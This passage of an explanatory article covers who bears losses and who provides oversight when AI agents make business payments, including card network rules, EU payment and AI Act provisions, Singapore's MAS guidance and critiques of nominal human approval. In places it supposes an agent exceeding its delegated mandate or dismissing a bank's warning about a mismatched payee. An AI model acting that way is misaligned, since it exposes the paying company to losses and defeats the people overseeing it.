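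The company may also have a claim against the firm that supplied the agent. According to the Mondaq alert, no statute settles such disputes, so courts would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The form of approval matters more in these disputes, because a manager who approved a card that accurately described the action would find it hard to argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

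With a standing limit, the dispute is likely to be about what the limit left out. The alert gives the example of a flight that meets all the traveller's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The payment for the returned machinery is similar, because the manager never wrote down that the lease had to be current. With an automated reviewer, the company agreed to let software decide, though it never agreed to this particular payment.

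### What card networks require

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on payments by agents. According to the Mondaq alert, both aim to slow adoption, clearly define what the user has delegated, and provide a secure environment for transactions. Visa requires a provider of agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the delegation, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent specification offers one way to keep such records.

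Compliance probably protects a provider from network fines, but it does not stop a customer from suing the provider for exceeding its authority. The alert therefore advises providers to pause and ask for confirmation when the merchant or amount is unusual, and to record what the user reviewed and when. It presents these measures as a defence for providers and merchants. A confirmation that protects the user from a bad purchase can also make the money harder to recover.

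Merchants and card issuers do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer asked an agent to buy. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a framework to give them access to that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). None of this would apply to the invoice if the company paid it by bank transfer.

### Strong customer authentication in the EU

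The EU has no special rules for agent payments. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) applies, including its requirement for strong customer authentication. Another law firm, Ashurst, says this authentication is necessary both when an agent initiates a payment and when it sets up a mandate for a merchant to collect money later.

If the agent can enter the password and code by itself, they don't show that a person agreed to the payment. The clearest way to comply is for the manager to authenticate the payment on their own device, with dynamic linking. The agent can still prepare the payment up to that point.

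Payments within a standing limit need another legal basis because the manager doesn't authenticate each one. The exemptions for trusted payees and for series of equal payments might cover the lease. Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as subscription charges, need no authentication at the time of payment, but Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that an agent's payment doesn't qualify as one under the text of the planned Payment Services Regulation. The text exempts only payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", and a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment.

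The mandate must also go to the payee, but an agent's mandate normally goes to the agent. The company could instead give the leasing firm a standing mandate to collect 48,000 euros a month. If the manager set up the mandate remotely with a payment provider involved, they would authenticate once. The leasing firm would then initiate each payment without the agent.

An automated reviewer's approval cannot replace authentication, because the reviewer is not something the payer knows, has or is. The exemption for a bank's own risk analysis does not cover a reviewer that the payer runs.

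The agent's supplier may have duties too. Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that software that initiates transactions from a customer's payment account may be a payment initiation service. Its supplier would then need a licence. Like Berryman, they find that agent payments are not merchant-initiated.

It is less clear who pays if the agent exceeds its mandate. Ashurst calls the question open, and ESMA's *EFIF SoCs meeting February 2026* (2026) records that the payment company Stripe raised liability as a policy issue with European regulators that month. PSD2 requires banks to refund payments that the payer did not authorise, but it lets a bank and a business customer set aside some of the rules on proof and liability. Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user authorised the specific payee,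 amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

| | Manager approved the request | Payment fitted a standing limit | Automated reviewer approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial account | Company generally bound if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Same | Same |
| EU authentication | Met if the manager authenticates this payment | Needs an exemption or a mandate to the supplier | Not met by the reviewer's decision |
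| Claim against the agent's supplier | Weak if the card was accurate | Depends on what the limit left out | Depends on the contract and who supplied the reviewer |
| Who must explain the decision inside the company | The manager | Whoever signed the limit | Whoever chose the reviewer and its rules |

### The new payment services rules

The Payment Services Regulation and a third directive will replace PSD2 if the European Parliament approves them. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament's vote is provisionally set for 14 December. If the EU publishes the text between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

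The best-known change will require banks to refund consumers whom a fraudster tricks by impersonating their own bank. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that a bank refusing such a refund must prove that the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. This change would not help the company, because it is not a consumer and someone who forges a supplier's invoice is impersonating the supplier, not the bank.

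A check of the payee's name against the account number would be more useful. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it for euro transfers since October 2025, and the regulation will extend it to all credit transfers about six months after the refund rules. If a forged invoice combines the real supplier's name with the forger's account, the bank can warn the payer before the money leaves. If an agent handles accounts payable, it may receive that warning before any person does. The company should make sure the warning appears on the manager's card, because it could be hard to blame the bank if the company's own agent dismissed it.

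### Article 14 of the AI Act

Payment law determines who bears a loss, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns whether people can control a system at all. It requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
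- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who is allowed to refuse a payment but has no time to read the card would have the authority but not the support. However, being aware of automation bias does not prevent it, and Article 14 does not set a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

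Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. This resembles dual control in banking. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

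The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Grabowski and Costea find that typical agent payments are not on the Annex III list, so Article 14 would not normally cover the invoice. They argue that the EU should add them. If it did, the company could not rely on an automated reviewer alone, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. A standing limit might be enough if someone monitored the payments and could stop them.

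### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), holds the institution accountable, whatever method of approval it uses. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee these risks with clear accountability. Under the guidelines, institutions should apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the risk.

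Institutions also remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate. If a bank bought an automated reviewer that approved a bad payment, it could not answer MAS by blaming the developer. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that MAS expects institutions to keep an inventory of AI uses that includes the people accountable. Institutions must also consider how much autonomy they have given a system when they assess its risk.

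According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the governance expectations apply from 7 October 2027, and the controls over a system's life cycle apply a year later. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

In July 2026 MAS published a more specific proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a framework for authorising an agent's actions, triggering human review and recording decisions before the agent acts. It covers payments, among other uses. An approval gateway does much the same for the invoice.

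However, Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Ignoring SAFR would not in itself break a MAS rule, though a bank that did so might struggle to explain how it controls its agents. The guidelines would cover the accounts-payable company only if it were a financial institution.

### An approver who only takes the blame

Many of these rules give a person a formal role in the decision. Critics object that this person may get the blame but have little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the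 blame even though a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

The finance manager could be in the same position. If the company sends 300 cards a month and expects an answer to each within seconds, the manager will probably approve a forged invoice sooner or later. A signed receipt then makes the manager easier to blame, even if they had too little time or information to judge the payment.

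*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes a related objection to laws that require oversight. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies can then make a flawed system look safe and help those who built or bought it avoid responsibility. Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. He studied government decisions, but the low catch rates in experiments with agents suggest that his concern also applies to approvals.

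The reply is that removing the approver doesn't return responsibility to whoever built or bought the system, and may leave nobody who has to explain the payment. The wider framework for AI agents from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, states that "Humans must remain accountable", and the country's digital ministry, MDDI, says that organisations should designate oversight roles. A named manager who can refuse a payment has a reason to check the invoice, and the company knows whom to ask about it afterwards. Refusal also stops the payment immediately, whereas a complaint about the agent's design may take months to change anything.

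This reply is convincing only when the manager can refuse in practice. It also doesn't show that the responsible person must approve each request. When a payment fits a standing limit, the person who signed the limit can answer for its terms. When an automated reviewer decides, an executive can answer for choosing it and accepting its known miss rate. For 48,000-euro payments, having a person decide each request is still easier to justify, because that person considers the actual loss rather than an average. But the manager should not answer alone for a mistake that the workload made likely.

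Companies also have a financial incentive to keep approvals nominal. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey figure that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of one banking customer-service agent's variable running costs. A company can reduce that cost by giving each approver more requests, and its records will still show a human approval for every one. MongoDB sells software to banks that use agents, so it has an interest in fewer checkpoints, and the figure comes from customer service, not payments.

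### Evidence that an approval was more than nominal

A log entry that reads "approved" is weak evidence. Osborne Clarke recommends recording who gave consent, the mandate and its limits, whether the payment triggered further authentication, and what the agent did. When a person approves the action, the company should also keep the approval card exactly as the manager saw it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the manager overlooked the new account number or was never shown it.

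The time a manager spends on each card is also useful evidence. A manager who regularly approves a full card in three seconds is probably not comparing the account with the supplier's records. A longer time is less informative, since the card may have been open on an unattended phone. Evidence that the manager opened the purchase order or called the supplier would be better.

Past refusals show whether the manager's decision had any effect. The company should be able to show that a refused payment stayed blocked and that nobody sent it by another route. How the company treated the manager afterwards also matters. If a director complained each time a refusal delayed a supplier's payment, the manager was formally allowed to refuse but had little power to do so in practice.

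A lack of refusals is harder to interpret. Forged invoices are rare, so a manager who approves every request may be checking carefully or reading nothing. Planted test requests can show which. Pan suggests looking for evidence that a checkpoint catches material problems or changes what the agent does, instead of only adding delay. He accepts, though, that a company may need a checkpoint for accountability even if the approver rarely intervenes.

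Most of this evidence also concerns people other than the manager. If the records show that the manager handled 40 cards in half an hour, the company should ask who set that workload and who decided what to leave off the cards.
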